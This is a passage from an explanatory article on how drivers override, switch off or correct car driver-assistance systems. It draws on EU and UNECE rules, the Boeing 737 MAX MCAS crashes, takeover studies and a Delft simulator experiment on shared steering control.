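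Drivers switch off different functions for different reasons. Most of those who disabled speed assistance told Which? that they didn't need it, while half of those who turned off lane keeping called it dangerous, annoying or distracting. A 75-year-old Hyundai owner in Greater Manchester said her car displayed a limit of 80 mph in a 30 mph zone and corrected her steering as she crossed the centre line to pass parked cars. MdynamiX's respondents scored their trust in lane keeping at 2.80 out of 5, against 3.76 for adaptive cruise control. They were less satisfied with lane keeping on country roads, where MdynamiX expects it to prevent the most harm, than on motorways.

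MdynamiX also found that people who felt very familiar with lane keeping rated it 3.49, while those who felt unfamiliar with it rated it 1.80. Better instruction might therefore help, but dislike may also cause unfamiliarity, because drivers who hate a function on the first day have little reason to get to know it.

Some of the distrust is justified. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) describes how Thatcham Research, a British test centre, drove three cars on real roads and compared the displayed speed limit with the actual one. The worst car showed the correct limit for 91.3% of the distance, above the 90% required for EU approval, but at only 74.3% of the places where the limit changed. The best car was correct for 98.39% of the distance and at 90.3% of the changes.

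The two measures differ because an error at a sign may last only a short distance. Suppose a car passes 20 changes of limit in 100 km and shows the wrong limit for 1.7 km after each of five changes. It is right for 91.5% of the distance but wrong at a quarter of the changes, which is when the driver is most likely to look at the display. All three cars also displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 5 and 100 mph. If adaptive cruise control follows the displayed limit, a mistake like that can make the car brake or accelerate hard.

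FERSI (2022) reports that tests commissioned by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, had led it to warn that an audible alert would irritate drivers and that they would probably switch it off. The European Commission noted the concern about annoyance in its memorandum on the rules and kept the sound as an option.

### Is an off switch enough?

The argument that an off switch gives the driver control rests on two plausible premises, neither of which holds for every car. The first is that a driver who can refuse a function is not subject to it, and the second is that a driver who is not subject to it is in control. If both held, a driver with an off switch would be in control however engineers trained the model behind the function and whatever the next update did to it.

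The first premise fails when functions are bundled. If one button turned off both lane keeping and emergency braking, a driver who disliked only the steering would have to put up with it or give up the braking. EU law forbids this bundle but permits others. For example, the Commission's rules let lane keeping switch off when the driver deactivates stability control, the system that brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. A driver who turns off stability control to get moving in deep snow may therefore lose lane keeping without choosing to, although the loss is small at such low speed and a light must indicate it.

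Defaults that return at each start also weaken the first premise. A driver who makes two trips a day and never wants lane keeping has to switch it off 730 times a year, with at least two actions each time. If she forgets, it stays on for that trip. Highways News' *New car speed limiter demanded by EU cannot be turned off permanently* presents this as a loss for drivers in its headline, but also quotes Jack Cousens of the AA, another British motoring organisation, who stresses that the driver retains control and can switch speed assistance off. Both descriptions are accurate, because the driver can switch the function off on any trip but cannot change the default.

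The balance may also change as a car ages. Manufacturers must supply the map data for speed assistance free for seven years and may then charge for it. They remain responsible for the system's accuracy for at least 14 years, but an owner who does not buy the updates could have outdated speed limits and a warning that still comes back on each time the car is started.

The second premise is mistaken because being able to switch a function off doesn't give a driver a say in what it does. The Hyundai owner in Manchester might well want lane keeping that corrects her steering if she drifts on a motorway but doesn't intervene when she passes parked cars, yet the switch only lets her choose between the existing function and none. Similarly, a driver who switches off cruise control because she would rather do 105 than 120 km/h loses the assistance she wanted to keep.

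How much safety a driver loses by switching a function off depends on the function. Haghani and colleagues cite an international study in which lane keeping reduced crash rates by 19.1% and emergency braking by 10.7%. According to AFMA, the largest reductions in the IAG research were up to 40% for sideswipes and up to 21% for head-on collisions. These figures cover the types of crash a function should prevent, so they can't be added up to give a driver's overall risk. Switching a function off can also make a driver safer. In the international study, adaptive cruise control was associated with an 8% higher crash rate, perhaps because drivers relied on it too much.

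Even so, an off switch is easier to use and test than subtler controls. The driver only needs to know that she no longer wants the function, not why a neural network brakes for shadows or which setting might stop it. Anyone can also check that the switch works, with a simpler test than a "gentle braking" setting would need. In the EU's test of lane keeping, an inspector deactivates the system, looks for the warning light, restarts the car and confirms that the light has gone out.

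The off switch also works when the model is wrong. A correction has to go through the system that made the mistake, so it may fail for the same reason. A good off switch bypasses that system, which makes it a sensible last resort, but only if the driver can still do the task without the function.

### Boeing's MCAS and what a switch takes with it

Two airliner crashes show what can happen when that condition fails. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted when a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS followed a written rule rather than a learned model. It relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings.

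The pilots could move the stabiliser back with thumb switches, a control called electric trim. Five seconds after they let go, MCAS could push the nose down again. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. Indonesia's accident report describes the captain countering MCAS more than 20 times. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The aircraft also had two cut-out switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, but the crew did not use them.

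The crew on the same aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault. They used the cut-out switches, trimmed the aircraft by hand with a wheel in the cockpit, and landed safely. The off switch worked as its defenders claim, stopping a faulty function that the crew had never heard of.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, after Boeing had reminded airlines of the cut-out procedure. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew used the switches. This disabled the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS, leaving only the hand wheel for trimming. The aircraft was flying very fast, which puts a heavy load on the stabiliser, and the first officer reported that trimming by hand was not working. The flight recorder shows two brief nose-up commands from the pilots' electric trim later in the flight, so the power must have been on again. About five seconds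 after the second command, MCAS pushed the nose down. All 157 people on board died.

On the previous generation of the 737, one of the two switches stopped automatic trim and left the pilots' thumb switches working. On the MAX, either switch cut both. With the older arrangement, the Ethiopian crew could have shut out MCAS and kept the thumb switches, which they needed to undo its effects. The design was not the only cause of the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board, in its comments on the final Ethiopian report, argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures, and criticised the report for including too little about how they had handled the aircraft.

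The comparison with cars has limits, because a driver can usually brake to a stop and a pilot cannot. Still, it suggests judging any off switch by whether it leaves the driver with at least as much control as she would have in a car without the function. Lane keeping would fail this test if switching it off also removed the power steering. A related safeguard in the EU's lane-keeping rules forbids the car from suddenly withdrawing significant steering support when the driver overrides a correction.

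Drivers can be as unaware of their car's systems as the Lion Air crew was of MCAS. Only 36% of the drivers in Brake's survey knew for certain which safety features their car had. A driver who does not know that a function exists is unlikely to look for its switch when the steering wheel moves by itself.

### When a function protects other people

In the cases so far, a driver who switches a function off gives up her own protection. Speed assistance also protects pedestrians, who have no say in whether it is on. The cyclists' federation ECF considers it possibly the most important tool for reducing deaths and regrets that drivers can turn it off. ETSC asked that drivers be able to switch the system off only at a standstill and never be able to switch off the speed limit display.

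The EU's General Safety Regulation instead lets drivers switch speed assistance off and requires that they can still exceed the limit while it is on. But the same law forbids anyone to deactivate the event data recorder, which stores a car's speed, braking and other readings around a crash for accident research. This ban is easier to justify because the recorder never acts on the car, so a mistake would produce a wrong file without making the car brake suddenly on a motorway.

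This suggests that the case for removing a switch depends on how much harm the function prevents to others and on what its errors do. Displaying the wrong limit does little harm, so ETSC's proposal to keep the display always on is reasonable. But a speed control that misreads a quarter of the changes in limit would, if it were always on, make a driver slow down for signs that do not apply to her, with other traffic close behind. If lawmakers remove its off switch, they should keep the override, because a driver who can override a wrong limit does not need to disable the whole system.

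Evidence from trials supports keeping speed assistance on by default. IIHS reports that speeding violations fell with every version used in a Swedish programme, in which several thousand drivers took part for more than a year. In an American trial, frequent speeders who volunteered for a warning at 8 mph over the limit also drove above that threshold much less. But volunteers differ from people who would never sign up. In a 2006 paper, *Would those who need ISA, use it?*, Samantha Jamson found that the drivers who stood to gain most from voluntary speed assistance tended to use it least.

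A switch that everybody can use will therefore fail to protect others from some of the most dangerous drivers. One response is to take the switch away from everybody, but some US states have begun to take it away from individuals instead. In 2025, Virginia passed a law that lets courts order speed limiters for drivers convicted of serious speeding, and Washington State passed a law on limiters for speeders that takes effect in 2029. This approach seems easier to defend than a universal ban on switching off, because it takes authority over top speed only from drivers who have misused it.

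Many US drivers say they would accept more than current US rules require. In a survey that IIHS published in 2025, more than 60% said they would accept visible and audible warnings when they speed, and about half would accept a car that actively slowed down. They were answering about a system that works, and might answer differently after a month with one that reads the limit as 80 in a 30 zone.

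### Euro NCAP's tests from 2026

Another approach is to leave the switch where it is and give drivers fewer reasons to use it. Euro NCAP, which gives cars in Europe their crash-test star ratings, used to award points for some assistance functions simply because they were fitted, and tested others under controlled conditions. A carmaker could earn those points with lane keeping that worked well on a test track but tugged at the wheel on country lanes. According to Which?, the assessment has included driving on real roads and taken driver-friendliness into account since January 2026. McNamara (2026) reports in *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped* that Matthew Avery of Euro NCAP has promised to improve the technology.

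In road tests, testers can drive past parked cars, through roadworks and along narrow lanes, and mark a car down if it interferes unnecessarily. Carmakers do not have to take part or score well, but 82% of drivers in Brake's survey called the safety rating important when buying a new car.

Euro NCAP's 2026 scheme also rewards interventions that depend on the driver's attention. A camera inside the car tracks her gaze. If her eyes are on the road as she moves towards the centre line, she is probably steering round something, and the car can hold back its correction. If she is looking at her phone, the same movement is more likely to be a mistake, so the car can warn or steer earlier. EU law already allows lane keeping not to intervene when the car detects an intended manoeuvre, and gaze data gives the software better evidence of her intent.

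If this works, the function can stay on and interfere less when the driver is paying attention, an option the off switch does not offer. However, a driver can look straight at a cyclist and still misjudge the gap, and a car that holds back because she is looking may then correct too late. The method also depends on a camera that many drivers do not want. In the Which? survey, 32% said they had turned off attention or drowsiness monitoring, and without it the car cannot adapt its corrections to where they are looking.

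## Taking over for a moment

When lane keeping steers towards a parked van, the driver can leave the function on and hold the wheel where she wants it until she has passed it. An override like this normally takes a few seconds. The driver notices a problem, decides to act and acts. The system then detects her input, gives her control, and either resumes or stays off.

Suppose a car with Level 2 assistance is doing 110 km/h when a van pulls into the gap ahead, and the car does not slow down. The driver has to notice that the gap is too short and that her car isn't reacting. She then has to decide whether to wait, because the car may be about to brake. In a car without assistance, she would know that the car wouldn't brake by itself. Once she presses the brake, the software compares the deceleration she wants with its own. If hers is greater, the car brakes as hard as she asks and speed control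 stays off.

If the car brakes for a shadow under a bridge, the driver can press the accelerator to keep her speed. This does not change how the software interprets the shadow, so the car may brake again if she lifts her foot before passing the bridge.

Steering is more complicated because the driver and an electric motor turn the same wheel, and because the car may hand back only part of the task. In General Motors' Super Cruise, a hands-free motorway assistant, turning the wheel suspends automatic steering while speed control continues. Automatic steering returns once the driver has settled in her lane and let go. In Tesla's Autopilot, for a long time, turning the wheel switched automatic steering off until the driver restarted it, but cruise control kept running until she braked. UNECE treats the period when the driver steers and software controls the speed as a temporary drop from Level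 2 to Level 1.

### How hard the driver has to turn the wheel

The software needs a threshold to tell a deliberate turn of the wheel from an accidental one. If the threshold is low, a driver who bumps the wheel with her knee while reaching for a bottle can switch off the automatic steering and may not notice that nobody is steering. If the threshold is high, she has to push hard against the motor to steer round a pothole. When the motor stops resisting, she is still pushing, so the car may swerve further than she intended.

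UNECE limits the force a driver needs to override the steering of a Level 2 system to 50 newtons. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is a torque of 9.5 newton-metres, while ordinary motorway steering with power assistance takes only a few. A car can therefore meet the rule and still feel hard to override.

Manufacturers can also require the force to last for a moment, so that bumps don't trigger the override. But if the software waits 0.3 seconds, a car at 110 km/h travels another nine metres before the driver has control, and a driver swerving around a tyre in the road may need that distance.

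Many cars also use force on the wheel to check that the driver is holding it. Some of the Tesla drivers applied just enough force to stop the reminders. This takes some control, because too little force triggers a warning and too much ends the automatic steering.

### What the UN rules require

Three UN regulations cover overrides. The oldest, *UN Regulation No. 79* (2019), applies to steering equipment in general, including lane keeping and emergency steering. Under it, the driver must be able to override assisted steering at any time by a deliberate action. For emergency steering, which swerves to avoid a collision, UNECE limits the overriding force to 50 newtons, the same as for Level 2 systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment proposed in 2020 lets testers measure this force with the car's own sensor or an external device such as a steering robot.

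Regulation 171 covers Level 2 assistance. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system that drives by itself on motorways and lets the driver look away until it signals her to take over. The two regulations treat the same movements differently.

| Driver's input | Level 2 assistance (Regulation 171) | Automated lane keeping (Regulation 157) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Overrides the automatic steering with no more than 50 newtons | Overrides it above a threshold of force and duration, which varies with her attention |
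| Braking harder than the system | Overrides speed control, which stays off until she acts again | Overrides speed control and switches the system off if she is holding the wheel |
| Accelerating harder than the system | Overrides speed control, which then resumes | May override speed control, and then switches the system off if she is holding the wheel |
| Input that risks an immediate collision | Driver's input has priority | System may weaken or suppress her input |

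The condition about holding the wheel prevents the car from being left without anyone steering. If a Level 3 driver brakes with her hands in her lap, UNECE does not allow the system to switch off. The system responds to the brake pedal, keeps steering and issues a request for her to take over. Using the indicator also triggers that request.

How hard the driver must push the wheel to take over steering depends on where she is looking. A system might respond to a light push if she is watching the road or checking her mirrors, but require a firmer one if she is reading. Requiring a firmer push makes sense for guarding against accidental contact, but it is less helpful when a driver looks up from a film, sees a stationary lorry and grabs the wheel, because the system may need a moment to detect that she is paying attention.

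Regulation 157 also lets the car suppress a driver's command, such as pulling the wheel towards a motorcyclist she hasn't seen. There is a good case for this power, because a person who has just looked up from a screen may well have missed traffic that the car has detected. But if the car has mistaken a spray of water for a motorcycle, it can block a correct decision at the worst moment. UNECE requires the car to record each time it weakens or suppresses the driver's input, so an investigator can at least find out later that it happened.

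UNECE is still changing these rules. In June 2026, the countries that apply the regulations adopted a second series of amendments to Regulation 171, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the amendments cover manoeuvres that the system starts by itself away from motorways, and those it starts while it is not asking the driver to keep her hands on the wheel. Such amendments normally take effect some months after the vote.

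Both changes make overriding harder in practice, even if the required force stays the same. A driver with her hands on her knees needs longer to reach the wheel, and on a town street she has less room to do so. Norway's representative warned that the extensions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series adds uses and does not repair safety defects, which does little to answer China's request.

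Further supplements to the original regulation and its first series of amendments go to a vote in November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). The latest changes to the other two regulations seem to matter less for overrides. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026) describes a May 2026 proposal about test conditions and steering after a technical failure, and its *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt automated lane keeping that authorities have already approved under a new regulation on automated driving.

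### Why drivers take over

For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) asked 103 Tesla users why they ended Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta, in interviews that the Delft team later reanalysed. The paper includes only reasons that came up at least five times. Some drivers took over because the car steered jerkily, moved towards traffic in the next lane or mistook a bike lane for its own. Others wanted to close a gap, overtake a slower vehicle or leave a route they considered wrong, and some just enjoyed driving.

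Drivers using Full Self-Driving Beta often took over before anything had gone wrong. They did so when they expected it to fail and trusted their own skill more, when a passenger was uncomfortable, or when they felt embarrassed in front of other road users. The number of takeovers is therefore a poor measure of how often the software fails, and a carmaker that uses overrides as training data has to allow for this.

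The sample was 91% male, and 30% of the participants were engineers. The interviews also took place before version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which replaced much of Tesla's hand-written driving code with a neural network in 2024. Complaints about jerky steering may therefore be out of date, but there is no obvious reason a newer network would change a driver's wish to overtake or to spare a nervous passenger.

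A later study had a more balanced sample and covered several makes of car. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025), in *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, interviewed 18 women and 17 men in the United States who had used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping together for more than six months. Some found the cars too aggressive, for instance in bends. One driver said the cruise control did not detect stop signs. The driver could brake for each sign and press "resume" afterwards, but had to do this so often in a neighbourhood with short blocks that there was no sense in using the function there.

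Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios distinguish ending a function in one situation from avoiding it over a longer period, and suggest that the first can lead to the second. They interviewed people at only one point in time, so they cannot say how often this happens.

People can explain their motives in interviews, but they don't remember every press of a pedal. Naturalistic studies capture some of what they forget by recording volunteers on their everyday trips. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) describes earlier work with data from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which researchers examined 428 disengagements among 14 drivers of Cadillacs with Super Cruise, or about 31 per driver. They counted only cases in which the automation ended completely, whether the driver or the system ended it, and excluded brief steering overrides that left the speed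 control running. They sorted the drivers' reasons into route, manoeuvre and moment-to-moment control.

The recordings do not include the drivers' explanations, so researchers had to infer the reasons from what happened on the road. A driver who ends the assistance just before an exit probably wants to leave the motorway, but she might also distrust the car near merging traffic. Fourteen drivers of one Cadillac system are also too few to establish a typical rate for other cars.

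Experiments can vary the danger directly. *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation reacting to merging and braking vehicles* (He, Stapel, Wang and Happee, 2022) reports an experiment in which 25 people supervised a Level 2 system in a driving simulator while other vehicles merged or braked hard in front of them. Perceived risk depended mostly on how the other vehicles moved relative to the car, and participants' braking was a good sign that they felt at risk. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite the study for the finding that drivers override when another vehicle cuts in at a short distance. People might brake sooner on a real motorway, where they could be injured.

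### Warned takeovers and silent failures

At 110 km/h a car travels about 31 metres per second. Suppose a stationary car blocks the lane 120 metres ahead, the assistance does not react, and the driver can brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit on a dry road. If she starts braking after two seconds, the car has already travelled 61 metres and needs another 58 to stop, so it stops just short of the obstacle. If she takes three seconds, only 28 metres remain and her car hits the obstacle at almost 80 km/h.

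The time drivers need to take over depends heavily on whether the car warns them. Most experiments give a warning and measure the time from it to the driver's first action. Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers reacted faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover, and when the warning used sound or vibration. They were slower with a phone or tablet in their hands.

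Drivers who react quickly can still take over poorly. In a simulator experiment with 32 drivers, *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold and colleagues, 2013), some drivers were warned seven seconds before an obstacle and others five. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally handled the takeover worse. Merat and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to manual* that drivers could need 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. A car that records a successful takeover as soon as it detects hands on the wheel may therefore do so too early.

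UNECE's rules for Level 3 systems allow for slow drivers by keeping the automation running. After the car asks the driver to take over, it must strengthen the warning within four seconds, and it normally may not begin an emergency stop for at least ten seconds. At 110 km/h, the car travels just over 300 metres in those ten seconds, but it is still steering and monitoring the traffic. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it stops about eight seconds later. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took 26 seconds to take over, by which time the car would already have stopped.

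In a silent failure, no alarm sounds, so the driver has to discover the error herself, often while the car still seems to be working properly. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) describes a test-track study in which 76 people supervised a car that drove very reliably until it failed to respond to a stationary car or a bag in its path. The researchers had told them about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of them hit the object while looking straight at it.

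Those 21 drivers had a working brake and could see the obstacle. Their delay came at the second step of an override, when the driver decides whether to act or trust the car to act. An attention camera would not have detected a problem. This is a serious problem for Level 2 rules, which rely on monitoring the driver's eyes and hands.

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which automatic steering failed without warning. Drivers' reaction times depended on how severe the failure was and how much else they had to think about. A sudden swerve is frightening, but it is more obvious than a slow drift, which can take the car a long way towards a barrier before anyone reacts.

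UNECE's Level 2 regulation partly accepts silent failures, in which the car doesn't detect its own error. The car must notify the driver immediately when it recognises that it has gone beyond its limits. The manufacturer must list any limits the car cannot recognise and convince the approval authority that they don't make the system unsafe. The Level 3 rules are stricter and require the system to recognise every situation in which it has to hand back control. But a car can only warn of errors it detects, so no alarm rule can eliminate silent failures.

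### Knowing which functions are still on

After an override, the driver can be wrong about what the car is still doing, a problem known as mode confusion. It is most likely after a steering override that leaves speed control on. Suppose a driver is following a lorry at 85 km/h with her cruise control set to 110. She steers onto the exit and feels that she is driving the car herself because she is steering. The lorry is no longer in front of her, so cruise control accelerates the car towards 110 just as the slip road begins to bend.

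Overriding the system with the accelerator can unexpectedly switch off the automatic steering as well. Under the 2024 UNECE text, Level 2 assistance may not operate above the highest speed limit of the country the car is in. Where that limit is 120 km/h, a driver who accelerates to 125 to pass a lorry may therefore lose the steering assistance. UNECE requires the manufacturer to plan for this, for example by keeping the steering on while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

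In 2019, IIHS published an experiment on how well people understand such changes. Eighty volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes E-Class with Level 2 assistance, and half of them first received a short introduction to the car's display. Most of those without the introduction struggled to understand why the steering assistance was temporarily inactive. The volunteers had nothing to do but watch, so the change may be even harder to notice while driving in traffic.

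UNECE's Level 2 rules prohibit interfaces that cause mode confusion with the car's other systems, and require the display to show whether the assistance is active or on stand-by. When the driver switches the system off, no other function may automatically take over continuous steering or speed control. The manufacturer can choose light, sound or vibration to signal a change of status. The Level 3 rules require both a sound and a visual signal when the system switches off, unless it has just sounded an alarm for the driver to take over.

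A sound for every steering override would help the driver on the slip road but irritate someone who steers round ten potholes on the way to work. It might be better to play the sound only when one function ends and another continues for more than a few seconds. Alternatively, a steering override that takes the car out of its lane could end speed control too, but then the car would start to slow down while overtaking. Whether that is safer depends on what the driver was trying to do, which is hard to tell from force on the wheel.

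### A decision or only a rescue?

An override always comes after the software has chosen something, even if it has only chosen to continue as before. Sometimes the driver is only limiting the damage and not really making a decision, as when she grabs the wheel because her car is drifting into the next lane. She didn't choose the situation, and only one response makes sense.

An override can be a real decision when the driver has more than one acceptable option and enough time to choose between them. One example is a driver who presses the accelerator to pass a lorry. The car was following at a safe distance and would have gone on doing so, but she preferred to overtake, had time to think about it, and got what she wanted. Many of the reasons Tesla users gave Nordhoff and De Winter for taking over were preferences of this kind.

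Even then, taking over has little lasting effect. Suppose a car moves into the left lane five times in half an hour and the driver steers back each time. The car will probably move left again, because her steering controls its position at that moment but doesn't change how the software chooses a lane. To change that, she needs a different control.

Someone might object that a driver who could have intervened and didn't has agreed to what the car did. People in charge of others often work this way. A head chef, for example, doesn't season every dish, but she still has control over the food because she tastes the dishes and can send one back. On this view, the driver also exercises control when she lets a manoeuvre pass, but an observer can see it only when she overrides the car.

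The comparison works only if the driver can object before the car acts. She cannot agree to a lane change that she learns about when the car is already halfway across the line. UNECE's 2024 text partly addresses this, since a car that starts a manoeuvre by itself should, where possible, inform the driver at least three seconds beforehand. At 110 km/h, the car travels 92 metres in three seconds, which gives her time to look in the mirror and object. If she has had this notice and lets the car continue, that is reasonable evidence that she accepts the manoeuvre. Without it, her silence may only mean that she hadn't noticed, or that she was waiting to see whether the car would correct itself, as the 21 drivers on the test track may have been.

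Carmakers could therefore improve the override by showing drivers earlier what the car is about to do, without changing the pedals or the steering threshold. This would help most with actions the software plans in advance, such as lane changes. It would not help with silent failures, because a car that has not detected an obstacle has no planned response to display.

### Passengers in driverless taxis

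Passengers in a driverless taxi cannot override the driving. Waymo, the Alphabet company that operates such taxis in several American cities, has used ordinary cars with a steering wheel and pedals, but it tells passengers not to touch them. The purpose-built taxi from Amazon's Zoox has no steering wheel or pedals.

A Waymo passenger can change the destination or add a stop in the app, press a button to request that the car pull over, and call a support agent. She cannot choose the lane, speed or following distance. After she presses the pull-over button, the car looks for a place that its software classifies as safe, and it may drive on for some distance before stopping. A passenger who feels sick on a bridge may have to wait until the car reaches the other side.

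The support agents also have limited power over the driving. Waymo explains that when a car meets a confusing situation, its remote staff can answer queries from the car or suggest a path, but the onboard software makes the final decision. This limit makes sense because remote staff see the street through cameras and a connection that may lag. However, it leaves a passenger who calls for help with someone who can mostly just make suggestions to the same software.

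In December 2024, a Waymo taking the technology entrepreneur Mike Johns to the airport in Arizona repeatedly circled a car park. He filmed himself asking a support agent to stop the car, and she asked him to open his app. Waymo later said the delay lasted about five minutes and fixed the fault with a software update. Johns was never in much danger, but a person at the wheel of a Level 2 car could have stopped the circling by steering out of the car park.

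Passengers in an ordinary taxi can't take the wheel, but they can ask the driver to slow down, and a considerate driver usually will. A driverless taxi could offer a "gentler ride" button that reduced its speed in bends and lengthened its following distance within safe limits. The software would still do the driving, but the passenger would have a say in the part of it she feels most.

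## Correcting the car while assistance stays on

A driver about to pass a lorry may want to move half a metre further away from it for a few seconds than the automatic steering would, while keeping the assistance on.

Whether she can do this depends on how the manufacturer has designed the steering. Under traded control, the driver and the system take turns steering. If she pushes the wheel hard enough, the motor stops steering until it restarts by itself or she restarts it. Under shared control, the driver and the system steer at the same time. The motor keeps steering while she pushes, and the car follows the sum of the two efforts. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) point out in *Design intent gets lost in translation* that she can then feel through the wheel what the system is doing, including adjustments too small to see.

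Lowering the set speed with a switch is the same kind of correction, but steering changes from moment to moment, so the driver has to correct it through the wheel.

### Torque at the steering wheel

A simple model of shared control adds up two torques, or turning forces:

torque on the wheel = driver's torque + guidance torque

guidance torque = gain × (target angle − actual angle)

The target angle is where the system would hold the wheel if nobody touched it. The gain, a number engineers choose, sets how hard the motor pushes for each degree between the target and the wheel's actual position.

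Suppose the gain is 0.5 newton-metres per degree, and the driver holds the wheel six degrees to the left of the target. The motor pushes back with 0.5 × 6 = 3 newton-metres, so she has to apply the same torque to keep the wheel there. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is about 16 newtons at the rim, well below UNECE's limit of 50 newtons. These figures are illustrative, and the model leaves out friction and the tyres' tendency to straighten the wheel.

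| Gain (newton-metres per degree) | Torque needed to hold the wheel 6° from the target | Force at the rim | How far 1 newton-metre moves the wheel from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 newton-metres | 3 newtons | 10° |
| 0.5 | 3 newton-metres | 16 newtons | 2° |
| 2 | 12 newton-metres | 63 newtons | 0.5° |

With the lowest gain, the driver can put the car almost where she likes, but a hand resting heavily on one side of the wheel could also pull it off course. Such a hand has little effect at the highest gain, but the driver then needs 63 newtons to steer six degrees away. That is more than UNECE permits, so the assistance would have to yield at a lower force.

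The right strength can also change during a trip. A driver whose attention has drifted needs firm guidance, but a minute later she may need a light wheel to avoid a pothole. Mueller and colleagues describe a solution some carmakers use. The motor resists strongly when the driver first turns the wheel, and the resistance falls rapidly as she keeps turning. An accidental knock from her knee therefore has little effect, but a deliberate turn soon becomes easy.

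A lower gain makes the motor easier to overpower but does not move the target. The driver has to keep pushing to stay away from it, and the car moves back when she lets go. If the system instead moves the target to match her steering, the guidance torque falls to zero and she can relax her arms. She then has decision authority over the car's position in the lane, because the motor works towards the position she chose.

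### The Delft simulator experiment

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared shared and traded control in a driving simulator at Delft. The 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and steered along a rural two-way road. They could not use the pedals, and the car kept to 50 km/h. Each run lasted just under two minutes, during which they had to overtake nine vehicles doing 40 km/h by moving into the opposite lane between oncoming traffic.

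The automation steered along a path the researchers had recorded in advance. On every automated run, this path led towards a motorcyclist, as if the system had failed to detect him. No warning sounded, and the car would hit the motorcycle unless the participant intervened. The researchers had told participants that the system was still in development and might cause collisions.

Each participant drove once without automation, then four times each with shared and traded control, in random order. Under shared control, the driver and the automation could both turn the wheel throughout. Under traded control, the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres, and resumed gradually once the driver's torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second. On a 19-centimetre wheel, 0.2 newton-metres is about one newton at the rim, so a very light touch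 was enough to take over.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results varied overall.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the silent failure | Faster | 1.33 |
| Largest torque the driver applied | Lower | 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | 0.35 |
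| Number of interventions | More | 1.37 |
| Steering conflict, steering reversals, smoothness, distance from the recorded path | No detectable difference | – |

George and colleagues suggest that shared control keeps drivers more engaged and reduces the need for forceful corrections. The two largest differences may come partly from the measurement, because the researchers had to detect reactions and count interventions differently for each kind of control. They measured time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if they kept their speed and direction, in the same way throughout. It is therefore the better evidence of a larger safety margin, although the difference is smaller.

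The researchers measured conflict by multiplying the driver's torque by the automation's whenever the two pushed in opposite directions and exceeded a threshold. They expected less conflict under shared control but detected no difference. With only 24 participants, the study could have missed one.

After each automated run, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control and whether the car understood their intentions. The researchers derived most of the statements from the four properties of meaningful human control. They predicted 15 links between these ratings and the driving data but confirmed only one: the more conflict there was at the wheel, the less participants felt that the car understood them.

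Participants who reacted more slowly to the failure felt more in control. This link was statistically significant (p = 0.014) but opposite to the prediction. With 15 tests, one or two can look significant by chance. The link between conflict and feeling understood (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of tests, but the link between slow reactions and control would not.

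To explain the second link, if it is real, George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction calls for a larger turn of the wheel, which may feel more like being in control. A driver could then feel most in control on the runs where she had left herself the least time. The results count against complacency as the explanation. People who feel in control may relax and react late, but participants reacted faster under shared control, when they also tended to feel more in control.

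The car in the experiment followed a fixed path with fixed settings, so it could not understand anyone. Whether participants felt understood must have depended on how well the path and the feel of the wheel happened to suit them. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning may be enough to create this feeling. As with the placebo controls in the social-media experiment, drivers have reason to be wary, because a light steering wheel can feel like agreement even if the system's target has not moved.

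Participants' written comments fit the measurements fairly well. Some liked that they could easily override the car and always had the wheel available. Four said that readjusting after abrupt takeovers took effort. One felt misunderstood when the car returned to its lane too early and nearly caused a crash.

George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings about shared control. The participants were 23 to 36 years old, came from the student and research community at Delft, and often had little experience of automated cars. They were in no physical danger, and each rating relied on a single question. The researchers also deliberately kept both kinds of control simple, without takeover warnings or a path that adapts to the driver.

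The experiment is also limited as a guide to designing real cars, because in every failure the driver could see the motorcyclist and the automation was wrong. A system that gave way easily would therefore perform well. The experiment did not include the opposite case, in which the car has detected a vehicle in the driver's blind spot and the driver is about to steer into it.

### Cooperative steering in cars on sale

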